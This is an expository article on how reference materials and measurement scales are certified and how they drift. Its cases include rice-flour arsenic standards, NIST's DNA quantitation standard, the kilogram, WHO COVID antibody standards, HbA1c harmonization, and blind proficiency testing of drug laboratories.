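ISO 17034 allows several ways of assigning the certified value. A single laboratory may measure it with a reference procedure of the highest quality, or a producer may combine two or more methods whose accuracy it can demonstrate, since different methods are unlikely to share the same errors. For a method-defined measurand (a quantity defined by the procedure used to measure it), a group of competent laboratories has to follow that procedure.

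Mass spectrometry and neutron activation both gave an average of 0.359 mg/kg for total arsenic in SRM 1568c. Their agreement is good evidence for that value because the first method dissolves the flour in acid and the second irradiates it whole. Nineteen outside laboratories averaged 0.343 mg/kg for the flour as it came from the bottle, or 0.380 mg/kg after correction for moisture. Before averaging, Wood and colleagues excluded five outlying results and seven with a missing or incorrect description of the method. The certified value is 0.367 ± 0.015 mg/kg.

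Three terms make up the uncertainty of a certified value:

u² = u_char² + u_bb² + u_stability²

The first, u_char, is the uncertainty from characterisation, the measurements used to assign the value. The second covers differences between bottles, and the third covers changes during storage and transport. The uncertainty of the assigned value in IMEP-107 had the same structure.

NIST's certificate gives only the total uncertainty, but the published data allow a rough reconstruction of its components. The averages of 0.359, 0.359 and 0.380 mg/kg have a standard deviation of 0.012, and dividing by √3 gives a u_char of 0.007. With 0.004 for differences between bottles and nothing for stability, u is √(0.007² + 0.004²), or 0.008 mg/kg. Doubling it gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.016, close to the certificate's 0.015. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement between sets of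 measurements, and blending the flour for longer would hardly reduce it. The effect is clearer for calcium, for which NIST's two methods gave 108 and 90 mg/kg and the certified value is 102.3 ± 15.8 mg/kg, an uncertainty of 15%.

The inorganic arsenic value of SRM 1568b has a narrower basis. It combines results from NIST and the National Metrology Institute of Japan, but both separated the arsenic compounds by chromatography and detected them with the same kind of mass spectrometer. Two institutes can catch each other's mistakes, but an error in the technique could affect both. The successor material allows a useful check, because its inorganic arsenic and two organic compounds add up to 0.361 mg/kg, which agrees with the certified total of 0.367 ± 0.015 mg/kg obtained from different measurements. NIST did not certify the separate compounds when it first issued the successor's certificate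 in 2022. It added them in March 2026, and the new certificate lists Japanese measurements alongside NIST's.

A certificate also sets conditions. The values for SRM 1568b apply to dry flour and were valid until 20 June 2025. NIST promised to monitor the material until then and to notify buyers of any important change. Producers differ in how they break down the uncertainty. A rice flour certificate from NMIJ, the Japanese institute, lists homogeneity, differences between methods and the correction to dry mass among the components.

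A certified value can go out of date because the material changes in its container, because the scale used to express the value shifts, or because the thing in the world that the material represents changes while the material and scale stay the same. Remeasuring the material will reveal the first kind of change but may miss the others, which matters to anyone considering using an AI model as a reference material. Each of the next three cases mainly illustrates one of these kinds of change.

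### DNA that absorbed more light

Forensic laboratories need to know how much DNA an extract contains before they copy it to make a profile. Too little DNA leaves parts of the profile missing, and too much produces false signals. Commercial kits include a DNA solution for calibration, but the concentration on its label isn't always right. In *Application of a DNA Quantitation Standard for Human Identity Testing*, Romsos, Kline and colleagues (2015) compared eight lots from one kit and warned that trusting the label could lead to errors of up to 50%.

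NIST introduced SRM 2372 in October 2007 to give laboratories and kit makers a common reference. It consisted of three solutions of human DNA, and NIST certified how strongly each absorbed ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 260 nanometres. By convention, an absorbance of 1 means 50 nanograms of double-stranded DNA per microlitre.

*Re-certification of NIST Standard Reference Material 2372 Human DNA Quantitation Standard* (Kline, 2013) reports that NIST found during a stability check that the absorbance of the three solutions had risen by 14%, 21% and 26%. The amount of DNA had not changed, but its paired strands had begun to separate, and single strands absorb more light. NIST took the material off the market in March 2012.

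How much this mattered depended on the use. Customers who checked their spectrophotometers with SRM 2372 could have concluded that an accurate instrument was reading 26% too high. Most forensic laboratories used it to calibrate quantitative PCR, which measures DNA by copying it and separates the strands anyway. NIST repeated the PCR tests and got much the same results as in 2007, so the material was still sound for this purpose.

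Before measuring the absorbance again, NIST added an equal volume of sodium hydroxide solution to separate all the strands, because no fixed factor converts absorbance to concentration for a mixture of single and double strands. The first solution then had an absorbance of 0.777. Doubling that to correct for the dilution and multiplying by 37, the conventional factor for single strands, gives about 57 nanograms per microlitre, compared with 52.4 in 2007. The values for the other two solutions rose from 53.6 to 61 and from 54.3 to 59.

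Romsos and colleagues explain that both conversion factors are conventions with no traceability to the International System of Units (SI). By changing from one to the other, NIST had corrected for a change in the material and also shifted the scale a little, so the increases of 9% to 14% do not mean that the tubes had gained DNA. Kline considered the difference within the noise of quantitative PCR, and the material went back on sale on 31 December 2012.

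For the successor, SRM 2372a, NIST stopped relying on absorbance. It divided the DNA solution among thousands of tiny droplets, copied the DNA in each, and counted the droplets that gave a signal. To turn the count into a concentration, NIST needed the volume of a droplet. The manufacturer had no traceable figure, so NIST developed a way to measure it. Each copy of the human genome weighs 3.031 picograms, so NIST could calculate the mass of DNA without either of the old factors. Whether the strands are paired still matters, because two separated strands can end up in different droplets and be counted twice. Romsos and colleagues therefore tested for single strands.

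### A kilogram with nothing above it

NIST could establish that SRM 2372 had changed because it had a spectrophotometer that did not depend on SRM 2372. From 1889 to 2019, there was no comparable independent check for the kilogram. It was defined as the mass of the international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps near Paris, and every chain of calibrations for mass ended at that cylinder.

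BIPM also kept official copies, and member countries had their own. BIPM compared these copies with the prototype in the 1880s, in the 1940s, and between 1988 and 1992. By the last comparison, most copies had become heavier relative to the prototype, by about 50 micrograms on average over the century. That is five parts in a hundred million, too little to matter in a shop but several times what the best balances could detect.

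The copies might have picked up material from the air, or the prototype might have lost some, perhaps through cleaning. Weighing one cylinder against another shows only the difference between them. Most of the copies had moved in the same direction, which suggested that the prototype had changed, but the copies had the same composition and similar treatment, so they could all have gained mass together. A consensus of laboratories that share a bias has the same weakness. By definition the prototype still weighed exactly one kilogram, so if it had lost 50 micrograms, the official mass of every other object had increased.

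A change lower down the chain was easier to identify. In 2014 BIPM took out the prototype for another round of comparisons and found that its working standards, the cylinders it used for everyday calibrations, had drifted from it by about 35 micrograms. BIPM could correct for the drift because the prototype was the reference for the working standards.

In May 2019 a new definition of the kilogram took effect, which fixes the Planck constant of quantum physics at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A laboratory can now determine an object's mass with a Kibble balance, which compares the object's weight with an electromagnetic force, or by counting the atoms in a silicon sphere. The prototype is now an ordinary object with a measurable mass, which had an uncertainty of about 10 micrograms when the definition changed.

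The new definition can't drift because it is based on a constant of nature, but the experiments that put it into practice can still be wrong. Results from different institutes disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed. Since February 2021, national institutes have therefore used a consensus value based on comparisons between these experiments, and they will do so until the experiments agree better.

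### Antibodies to a virus that changed

The World Health Organization (WHO) had to create a scale for antibodies that stop the COVID-19 virus from infecting cells, because nobody can weigh them. People who recover from COVID-19 have these antibodies, and laboratories measure them by diluting a person's plasma until it no longer protects cells in a dish. That dilution, called a titre, depends heavily on the cells, the virus stock and the procedure. *SARS-CoV-2 neutralising antibody testing in Europe* reports that when 12 European laboratories tested the same 15 plasma samples blind, their results differed almost a hundredfold.

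Plasma contains a mixture of antibodies that attach to different parts of the virus, so its power to neutralise the virus can't be expressed as the amount of any one molecule. *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines* explains that WHO chose an arbitrary unit for this reason. The candidate standard was a pool of plasma from 11 people who had recovered. WHO (2020) reports that 51 laboratories evaluated it with 125 methods, including tests of neutralisation and tests that only detect whether antibodies bind to a piece of the virus. The study was meant to show whether results agreed better when laboratories expressed them relative to the pool. WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* records that in December 2020 WHO adopted the pool as its first international standard for these antibodies and assigned it 250 international units (IU) per ampoule.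 The ampoule defined the unit, as the cylinder near Paris had defined the kilogram.

To use the standard, a laboratory tests it alongside its own samples. Suppose the dissolved standard contains 1,000 IU per millilitre. One laboratory finds a titre of 400 for a patient and 1,000 for the standard, and a less sensitive laboratory finds 40 and 100. Both report 400 IU per millilitre, because dividing by the standard's titre cancels any difference that changes both titres by the same factor.

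In the European comparison, calibration with a shared reference reagent reduced the variation between laboratories about tenfold. That reagent was not the WHO standard, but the method was the same. The results for binding tests were poorer. *Harmonization of Determination of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* describes one study of five methods in which the WHO standard brought no significant improvement after a first vaccine dose. Another study found a marginal gain, and a third found that agreement improved on average but the tests were still not interchangeable. Binding tests use different pieces of the virus, and a vaccinated person may not have the same mix of antibodies as the 11 donors. Dividing by the standard can't cancel that difference, a problem known as a lack of commutability.

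Demand for the first standard was so high that stocks ran out by August 2021, according to WHO (2022). Its replacement was pooled from seven people in the United Kingdom who had recovered between May and August 2020. Laboratories measured the new pool against the old one so that the unit would carry over, and WHO assigned the new pool 356 IU per ampoule, or 1,424 IU per millilitre once dissolved.

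The two standards matched only for the early virus. NIBSC's *2nd International Standard for anti-SARS-CoV-2 immunoglobulin* (2022), the instructions from the British institute that supplies the standard, gives the strength of the new pool relative to the old one for each variant. If the two pools were interchangeable, the figure would be about 1,424 for every variant, but it was 680 for Gamma and 1,882 for Omicron. Both pools came from people infected early in the pandemic. The figures are for guidance only, but they suggest that a Gamma result could differ by a factor of two depending on which standard the laboratory had used.

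The change in the virus caused a larger problem. *Assessment of the Biological Impact of SARS-CoV-2 Genetic Variation* tested another reagent made from plasma of people infected early in the pandemic. The reagent neutralised the first form of Omicron 60 times less well than the original virus, and two later forms 420 and 450 times less well. A laboratory can hardly calibrate an Omicron test with plasma that barely affects Omicron. It could not reuse an earlier correction either, since *Meeting Report From "Correlates of Protection for Next Generation Influenza Vaccines"* notes that a calibration factor for an early strain did not apply to Omicron.

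The material in the ampoules was still sound, and a unit meant the same as it had in 2020, but the ability to neutralise the 2020 virus had become a poor guide to protection against the virus then in circulation. Better storage would not have prevented this, and testing the old plasma against the old virus would not have revealed it. NIBSC therefore tells laboratories to use the second standard for neutralisation tests only with virus from 2020, and WHO established a separate standard for variants. The variant standard is a pool of plasma from 265 people who had been vaccinated and had also caught Alpha, Beta or Delta. None of them had caught Omicron when they gave plasma, so this standard may also become less useful as the virus continues to change.

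## Bringing many methods onto one scale, the case of haemoglobin A1c

The WHO antibody standard improved agreement between laboratories only where their methods responded to it as they did to patients' blood. Haemoglobin A1c, a routine blood test for diabetes, posed the same problem, but chemists have had three decades to work on it, and what they measure has not changed. In the early 1990s a patient's result could depend more on the laboratory than on the patient. Today about 2,500 laboratories using 25 commercial methods mostly agree to within a few per cent. Two reference systems made this possible, one based on an old method and the other on a defined molecule. Many doctors still use the numbers from the old method.

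### Why the same blood gave different numbers

Glucose in the blood attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) is haemoglobin with glucose attached to the first amino acid of the protein's beta chain. No enzyme controls the reaction, so the more glucose there is, the more HbA1c forms. Red cells circulate for about 106 days, so the share of haemoglobin that is HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over that time, with the last 30 to 60 days counting most. *HbA1c method performance*, a review by English and Lenters-Westra of how the HbA1c test improved, reports more than 100 commercial versions of the test.

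These versions do not all detect the same thing. Some separate haemoglobin by electrical charge, which glucose alters slightly. Others use antibodies or enzymes that act on the end of the beta chain. A third type, affinity chromatography, captures any haemoglobin with glucose attached, whether at the end of the beta chain or at one of about 15 other places. According to Weykamp's *HbA1c*, molecules with glucose only at those other places make up about half of what the column captures, so without calibration the method would read roughly twice as high as one that detected only HbA1c. Older charge-based methods also counted some haemoglobin that had no glucose at the end of the beta chain but had nearly the same charge as HbA1c.

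Laboratories reported different quantities. Some gave HbA1c, some gave HbA1 (which includes other minor fractions), and some gave all haemoglobin with glucose attached. To deal with this, the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which runs proficiency tests for medical laboratories, had to start grouping its survey results by what each laboratory had measured. *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results* (Naito, Goldstein and colleagues, 1991) describes the change.

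The usual measure of spread is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. English and Lenters-Westra put the CV between laboratories at more than 20% before 1993. For a sample with a mean result of 7%, the standard deviation would have been at least 1.4 percentage points, and about a third of laboratories would have reported less than 5.6% or more than 8.4%. Under the American Diabetes Association's current criteria, as listed in MLO's *Hemoglobin A1c testing and diabetes management*, a value under 5.7% is normal and 6.5% or more means diabetes.

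This became more serious in 1993, when the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) ended. Over nine years it had shown that the risk of damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves closely follows a patient's HbA1c. Doctors could now aim for a number, and the general target became 7%, as measured by the trial's own laboratory. A patient whose local laboratory read 1.5 points lower could appear to meet the target while running the risk that the trial had found at 8.5%.

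### Anchoring everyone to the trial

According to NGSP's *Background*, the professional association of American clinical chemists set up a committee in April 1993 to make HbA1c results comparable with the trial's. The trial's equipment was still running for a follow-up study of the same disease, so the committee recommended the trial's method as an interim reference while others looked for a better one and for ways to make pure standards. The resulting programme began in 1996 as the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program and now uses only its initials, NGSP.

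The method separates haemoglobin by charge on a resin called Bio-Rex 70. The central laboratory that set the original calibration still runs it, and three more laboratories run it as backups. Secondary reference laboratories use faster, routine methods that they have calibrated to match, and the programme checks these laboratories every month. To get an instrument certified, a manufacturer measures fresh blood samples alongside a secondary laboratory and adjusts the instrument's calibration until the results agree. A hospital that buys the instrument then gets results on the trial's scale without doing any of this itself.

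Even the trial had needed a small version of this procedure. It switched to a more automated instrument partway through, after comparing it with the original, and kept sending blinded samples to both for the rest of the study to check that they still agreed.

Clinical chemists call NGSP's approach harmonization, which means choosing one method by agreement and adjusting the others to match it. The approach worked quickly. *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*, a review from the programme's point of view, reports that by the end of 2002, 98% of about 2,000 surveyed laboratories gave their results as HbA1c or its equivalent.

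The drawback was that an NGSP percentage is a method-defined measurand. NGSP chose this deliberately, though chemists had feared that inorganic arsenic in rice might turn out to be method-defined. A result of 7% means that the Bio-Rex 70 method would have given 7%, including whatever else leaves the column with the HbA1c. Nobody could prepare a sample of known NGSP value by weighing out its ingredients. The WHO's antibody unit is also set by convention, but it is defined by the contents of an ampoule, whereas the NGSP percentage is defined by a procedure that somebody has to keep performing.

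Choosing a method by agreement also makes results comparable only among the laboratories that adopt it. Japan and Sweden had chosen other methods, both more selective than Bio-Rex 70. Each country's programme made results consistent among its own laboratories, but the Japanese, Swedish and American programmes still gave different numbers for the same blood. Japanese results were 0.4 percentage points lower than American ones, so a Japanese patient at 6.6% and an American patient at 7.0% had the same amount of HbA1c.

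### Defining the molecule

The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) set out in the mid-1990s to build a reference that did not depend on any country's routine method. It first defined the measurand, the quantity to be measured. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives this as haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly attached to the first amino acid of one or both beta chains, whether or not it also carries glucose elsewhere.

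Chemists then purified HbA1c and HbA0, which is haemoglobin without glucose at that position, and mixed them in known proportions to calibrate a new reference method. *Approved IFCC Reference Method for the Measurement of HbA1c in Human Blood*, by Jeppsson, Kobold and colleagues, describes the method. An enzyme first cuts the haemoglobin into pieces. The piece from the start of the beta chain is six amino acids long and either carries glucose or doesn't. The laboratory separates the two forms and measures each by mass spectrometry or capillary electrophoresis. Other glycated or similarly charged molecules now have little effect on the result, because the method counts only that one piece. The result is reported in millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol), which is the same as parts per thousand.

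The new method showed that the trial's percentages had been too high all along, by nearly two points. By measuring the same blood in both networks, the two organisations established what they call a master equation:

NGSP (%) = 0.0915 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.15

For the usual treatment target of 53 mmol/mol, this gives 0.0915 × 53 + 2.15, or 7.0%. Converting 53 per thousand directly to a percentage gives 5.3%, so about 1.7 points of the 7% come from the old method's lack of selectivity. Blood with no HbA1c would read 2.15% on the NGSP scale.

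| Use in the clinic | IFCC, mmol/mol | The same as a plain percentage | NGSP, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of diabetes | 48 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| General treatment target | 53 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Level above which to strengthen treatment | 64 | 6.4 | 8.0 |

The IFCC could have reported true percentages, but a patient's result of 7% would then have become 5.3% with no change in their condition. English and Lenters-Westra explain that a completely different set of numbers seemed less likely to confuse people than a slightly smaller one. European law also required SI units where possible. English and Lenters-Westra cite a study in which patients' blood sugar control stayed the same after the units changed. The main diabetes organisations later agreed that laboratories should report both numbers, though many report only one. Japan moved to NGSP percentages in 2014, which English and Lenters-Westra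 consider a step back scientifically.

An equation like this is useful only if it stays accurate. In *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c*, Weykamp, John and colleagues examined 12 rounds of comparisons between the IFCC network and the national programmes. The relationship with NGSP did not drift (0.000 points a year). The relationship with the Swedish scale drifted by 0.016 points a year, which could have been chance, and the relationship with the Japanese scale by 0.030 points a year, which was statistically significant and would add up to 0.3 points in a decade.

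When two scales diverge, comparing them can't show which one changed, as BIPM found with the kilogram and its copies. With haemoglobin A1c, the IFCC and NGSP scales stayed consistent with each other while Japan's diverged from them, so the Japanese scale is more likely to be the one that changed. A country with only its own conventional method could not have noticed such a change.

### Fresh blood and processed blood

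Creating a common scale is easier than getting every laboratory's results onto it. Early on, American chemists tried a "universal calibrator", a sample that every laboratory could measure and use to adjust its results. It worked for only some methods. Manufacturers often freeze, dry or otherwise process the blood in calibrators and test samples to preserve it, and NGSP explains that processing can make a method respond to it differently than to a patient's blood.

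The missing property is commutability. A material is commutable if different methods respond to it as they do to real samples. This depends on both the material and the particular set of methods, so a material can be homogeneous and stable, and have a correct certified value, without being commutable.

Suppose methods X and Y agree on every patient's fresh blood, and both give 7.0% for one patient. The organiser of a proficiency test sends out freeze-dried blood, for which X gives 7.0% but Y gives 6.5%, so the methods appear to disagree. If the maker of Y responds by raising all its results by 8%, both methods will pass the next test, but Y will give 7.6% for the patient while X still gives 7.0%. Testing with the freeze-dried sample will never reveal this new disagreement.

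Something close to the second error happened to instruments that doctors use in their own surgeries. English and Lenters-Westra describe a 2014 evaluation of seven of these, in which three had a commutability problem with the IFCC's frozen calibrator and gave results that were too low on fresh blood from patients. Some such instruments don't work properly with samples in which even a few red cells have burst, according to Weykamp, and freezing bursts red cells.

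The IFCC's purest material, mixtures of HbA1c and HbA0, calibrates the reference method very well but is the worst in this respect, because routine instruments are designed to measure blood. The network therefore uses the reference method to assign values to pools of whole blood, each from at least ten donors. It prepares eight pools a year, and manufacturers use them to set the values of their own calibrators. A reference laboratory in the Netherlands supplies fresh samples, in some cases every week, to manufacturers whose instruments need unfrozen blood.

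CAP's survey needed the same change because processed samples could not show whether laboratories agreed on patients' results. In 1996 CAP began a pilot survey with fresh pooled blood, which it sends on cold packs by overnight courier. NGSP uses the results to check whether its programme works. The secondary reference laboratories measure the same blood to set the target values. In 2021, for example, nine of them each measured every sample three times on each of two days, according to the College of American Pathologists' *2021 hemoglobin a1c results* (2021).

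Whole blood doesn't suit every method either. The College of American Pathologists' *2018-A Hemoglobin A1c Survey Discussion* (2018) covers the A1cNOW+, a device that normally takes blood from a pricked finger. Fingertip blood lacks EDTA, which laboratories add to stop clotting, and the manufacturer advises against using EDTA with blood from a vein too. CAP compared users of this device only with one another. This avoids blaming them for errors caused by an unsuitable sample, but their consensus value, like any other, may be wrong.

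### Tighter limits and the 2026 survey

Agreement improved steadily for years. *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) lists the CV for all laboratories and methods together since 2010. The CV was about 4% in the first survey of 2010, mostly around 3% in 2018, and between 2.2% and 2.7% in early 2022, and it has not fallen since.

Professional goals became stricter as the methods improved. In 2013 Weykamp gave 3% as the acceptable CV between laboratories that use the same method, and current guidelines recommend less than 2.5%. Even after the first improvements, one laboratory in five did not meet the criteria for optimal diabetes care, according to the title of a study that Westgard (2011) discusses in *Quality of HbA1c, 2011, Part 2*.

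CAP now accepts a result within 6% of the target. It could not have set this limit in 1993, when the CV was 20%. If results scatter normally around the target with no overall bias, only about 24% of laboratories would have passed then, compared with about 87% in 2010, when the CV was 4%, and about 98% now, when it is 2.6%. Customers learn little about which laboratories to avoid when three quarters fail or nearly all pass.

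The second problem came up when the US government decided to regulate proficiency testing for HbA1c. In February 2019 its health insurance agency proposed a limit of ±10%. According to Genzen in the magazine *CAP TODAY*, diabetes and heart organisations, among others, objected because most methods could already do much better. Under the same assumptions, that limit would fail about one laboratory in 10,000 at today's CV. It would also have allowed a laboratory to report anything from 5.9% to 7.1% for a patient exactly at the diagnostic threshold of 6.5%.

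The agency settled on ±8%, which has applied to all American HbA1c surveys since January 2025. CAP kept its stricter limit of ±6%, and the laboratories it accredits must still show that they meet it and document what they did about any result outside it (NGSP, 2026). Even ±6% allows results from 6.1% to 6.9% for the patient at the threshold.

These percentages also look stricter than they are, because of the 2.15 in the master equation. Six per cent of an NGSP result of 7.0% is 0.42 points. Dividing by 0.0915 converts that to 4.6 mmol/mol, which is 8.7% of 53. The constant adds to the NGSP result but not to the error, so the same error is a smaller share of the result. A laboratory's CV is likewise lower in NGSP units than in IFCC units, so comparing CVs requires knowing which scale they come from.

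In the second survey of 2026, more than 2,500 laboratories measured five blood samples.

| NGSP target, % | Average of all laboratories, % | Lowest and highest method averages, % | CV for all laboratories | Laboratories within ±6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.79 | 5.79 | 5.60 and 5.94 | 2.7% | 98.5% |
| 6.34 | 6.33 | 6.17 and 6.55 | 2.6% | 98.8% |
| 6.91 | 6.90 | 6.70 and 7.17 | 2.5% | 98.8% |
| 8.01 | 8.00 | 7.56 and 8.35 | 2.7% | 97.4% |
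| 9.71 | 9.71 | 9.39 and 10.18 | 2.7% | 96.8% |

The average across all laboratories is almost exactly on target, but the methods still differ, and a patient gets only one laboratory's result. For the blood sample at 8.01%, users of the Siemens Dimension Vista reported 7.56% on average and users of the Tosoh G8 reported 8.35%. Weykamp says that doctors commonly treat a difference of 0.5 points between two tests as a real change. If a clinic replaced the Siemens instrument with the Tosoh, a patient's result could rise by 0.8 points and they could seem to have got worse, with no change in blood sugar.

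The Tosoh G8 also shows why a test needs an outside target. The 205 laboratories using it agreed closely on the highest sample, with a CV of 1.4%, but their average was 0.47 points too high. The upper limit was 0.11 points above that average, so one would expect about a fifth of them to exceed it. Rohlfing reports that the lowest pass rate for any method was 81.3%. If CAP had compared these laboratories only with one another, as it did with users of the A1cNOW+, nearly all would have passed.

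A hospital could not have learned this from a certificate, because NGSP certifies a method at the factory, using one instrument and one batch of chemicals under the best conditions. The survey covers many batches, instruments and operators. English and Lenters-Westra also note that some manufacturers check each new batch against an older batch of their own rather than against the IFCC's blood pools, so small errors could build up unnoticed.

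Westgard QC's *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK* describes a case from 2024 in which the calibrators seem to have been sound. Some customers of the manufacturer Trinity Biotech got discrepant results. The company tested its stored calibrators against the IFCC's, and every batch passed. It told customers to maintain the instruments more regularly and to watch for one sample contaminating the next.

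English and Lenters-Westra advise a laboratory with a poor survey score to look for the cause together with the manufacturer. They warn strongly against multiplying its results by a correction factor, because the results would no longer trace back through the manufacturer's calibration to the reference method. The correction would also hide the fault from the next survey.

CAP also sometimes has to leave a sample without a target, as it did in the third survey of 2021, when the reference measurements for one sample varied unusually widely. Participants' results for that sample had a CV of 4.0%, compared with 2.4% to 2.7% for the other four.

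### A convention or a defined substance

NGSP's choice of an imperfect method looks sensible in hindsight. The IFCC did not approve its reference methods until July 2001, eight years after the trial ended, and patients needed comparable results before then. The trial had also linked results from the old method to eye damage, and even a perfect chemical definition of HbA1c could not have supplied that link. Because NGSP matched other methods to the one used in the trial, laboratory results corresponded to a known risk from the start.

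But a conventional anchor depends on its original procedure. If every laboratory stopped running Bio-Rex 70 and no other reference existed, nobody could settle a dispute about what 7% means. Improving the procedure would not help, because a more selective resin gives lower numbers and so measures something else. By contrast, two quite different techniques already implement the IFCC's definition, and a better one could replace them without changing the scale.

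The definition is also useful for work unrelated to the trial. *Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant*, a study of how fast glucose attaches to haemoglobin, uses IFCC values because its calculations depend on the actual number of molecules. Using NGSP percentages instead would count the old method's excess, about 1.7 percentage points at a result of 7%, as HbA1c.

The two systems now depend on each other. The major manufacturers calibrate their instruments to the IFCC method, and the instruments convert the result to an NGSP percentage with the master equation. This keeps the scale tied to a defined molecule, which holds it steady, while letting doctors compare results with the trial's. The arrangement was possible because the old method's excess was nearly constant. Hoelzel, Weykamp and colleagues (2004), in *IFCC reference system for measurement of hemoglobin A(1c) in human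 blood*, found a firm and reproducible link between the reference method and the national ones. If the excess had varied greatly between patients, no equation could have converted the trial's results, and doctors might have had to choose between a well-defined number and one with known medical meaning.

The methods still disagree for some patients. Fetal haemoglobin, which a few adults have in large amounts, has no beta chain and picks up glucose at about a third of the normal rate. Antibody and affinity methods therefore give results that are too low for these patients. Calibration on ordinary blood can't correct this error, which becomes substantial once fetal haemoglobin exceeds 10 to 15% of the total.

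A correct HbA1c result can also mislead a doctor about a patient's blood sugar. In a patient whose red cells die early, haemoglobin has less time to collect glucose. Weykamp's example is a result of 43 mmol/mol (6.1%), which implies a high risk of diabetes if the patient's red cells are short-lived and a low risk if they are long-lived. Even if every laboratory in the survey agreed on that result, the doctor would still need to know how long the patient's red cells live.

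## What drug-testing laboratories did when they did not know they were being tested

The laboratories in the HbA1c survey know which samples come from the College of American Pathologists. A laboratory that wants a good score could give those samples to its best analyst, or test each one several times and report the average. The high pass rates therefore show how well laboratories measure samples they know someone will check, which may get more attention than patients' samples.

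A proficiency test of this kind is open, meaning that the laboratory knows it is being tested. In a blind test, the sample is disguised as an ordinary one. American researchers and government agencies have used both kinds of test on drug-testing laboratories since the 1970s.

### The same urine, sent openly and in disguise

A urine test sample is easy to disguise as a patient's, because laboratories already receive so much urine in plain bottles. Methadone clinics, which treat heroin addiction with a substitute opioid, send patients' urine to laboratories to check that the patients are taking the methadone and no other drugs. A researcher can add a known amount of a drug to clean urine and ask a clinic to send it in with its patients' samples.

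LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues published a comparison of open and blind proficiency testing in *Public Health Reports* in 1977. Most laboratories did acceptably on urine samples mailed to them as a proficiency test, but many did poorly on identical samples submitted as if from patients. Since the samples were the same, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

*Urine Testing for Drugs of Abuse* (Hawks and Chiang, 1986), a handbook from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, describes a nationwide programme that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) ran from 1973 to 1981. Every three months CDC openly sent each participating laboratory 10 samples, with a pass mark of 80%. Some laboratories could not stay above the pass mark even though they knew they were being tested. CDC also sent the same samples, disguised, to a limited number of selected laboratories, and some did worse than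 they had in the open test.

Hansen, Caudill and Boone of CDC published the blind results in *Crisis in drug testing* (1985). The 13 laboratories in the study served 262 methadone treatment facilities, and CDC submitted its samples through these facilities, presented as patients' urine. The table gives the range of error rates across the laboratories.

| Drug | Missed when present | Reported when absent |
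|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

The laboratories' miss rates for samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. A single very bad laboratory can set the top of such a range, so the bottom is more informative about the group. Every laboratory missed at least 11% of the samples with barbiturates and at least 19% of those with amphetamines.

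False positives were mostly less common than misses, but one laboratory reported methadone in two thirds of the samples that contained none. Nearly every real patient at these clinics was taking methadone, so the laboratory's staff may have come to expect it. A patient with no methadone in their urine may be selling the doses, and a false positive hides that from the clinic.

Three years earlier, CDC staff had already written in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) that good results on mailed samples do not necessarily imply good results on patients' specimens. They found blind surveys difficult to run, but wanted them wherever clinics and laboratories could work out the logistics.

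### Other reasons for a worse blind score

Effort may not explain the whole gap, because a disguised sample also passes through more hands. Someone at the clinic labels and stores it, a courier delivers it, and a clerk at the laboratory logs it among hundreds of others. If two bottles get swapped on the way, the laboratory will get a bad score even if the chemist's work is flawless. The blind score is closer to what a clinic experiences, but it doesn't show where the fault lies.

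The sample also has to pass for real urine, both to the staff and to the chemistry. In the handbook that Hawks and Chiang edited, the consultant Robert Willette explains that some programmes stretched human urine with a synthetic substitute, which could interfere with the test or give the sample away. Adding the pure drug isn't always enough either. The body converts much of its morphine into another compound, so a realistic morphine sample needs both. These are the same concerns about commutability that arose with processed blood, plus the need for secrecy. (Willette's company sold a blind testing service, so he had an interest in the subject.)

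Blind testing also doesn't make up for a bad scoring rule. The US military started testing its personnel for drugs in 1971 and soon had a blind programme. The National Laboratory Certification Program's *A “Personal” History of Drug Testing* (2020) describes how field units received prepared samples every month, poured them into their usual containers and put them among their own samples. Laboratories got better marks for detecting smaller amounts of a drug, and detecting the least became a matter of pride. Because they couldn't tell test samples from real ones, they had to lower their thresholds for everybody to compete, and this competition contributed to false positives. It eventually led to fixed cutoffs, concentrations below which a laboratory reports a sample as negative.

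### Better results in the late 1980s

The American government was by then preparing to drug-test its own employees and needed to know how to accredit laboratories. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, ran a pilot with 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. They sent out urine samples, some drug-free and some with drugs added at levels comparable to casual use, both openly and in disguise. The laboratories did about as well on the open samples as those in existing programmes. They were less accurate on the disguised samples, where the additional errors were apparent false negatives, drugs the laboratories seemed to have missed.

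The word "apparent" matters because Davis and colleagues reported significant difficulties both in carrying out the blind tests and in comparing them with the open ones. Cutoffs, for example, can distort the comparison. Suppose a client and a laboratory have agreed a cutoff of 100 nanograms per millilitre, and a disguised sample contains 60. The laboratory correctly reports a negative, but an organiser who expected it to find the drug will record a miss. If the same sample arrives in an open test, the laboratory may report everything it can detect and get full marks. The pilot also suggests carelessness, but these problems make it weaker evidence than the 1977 comparison.

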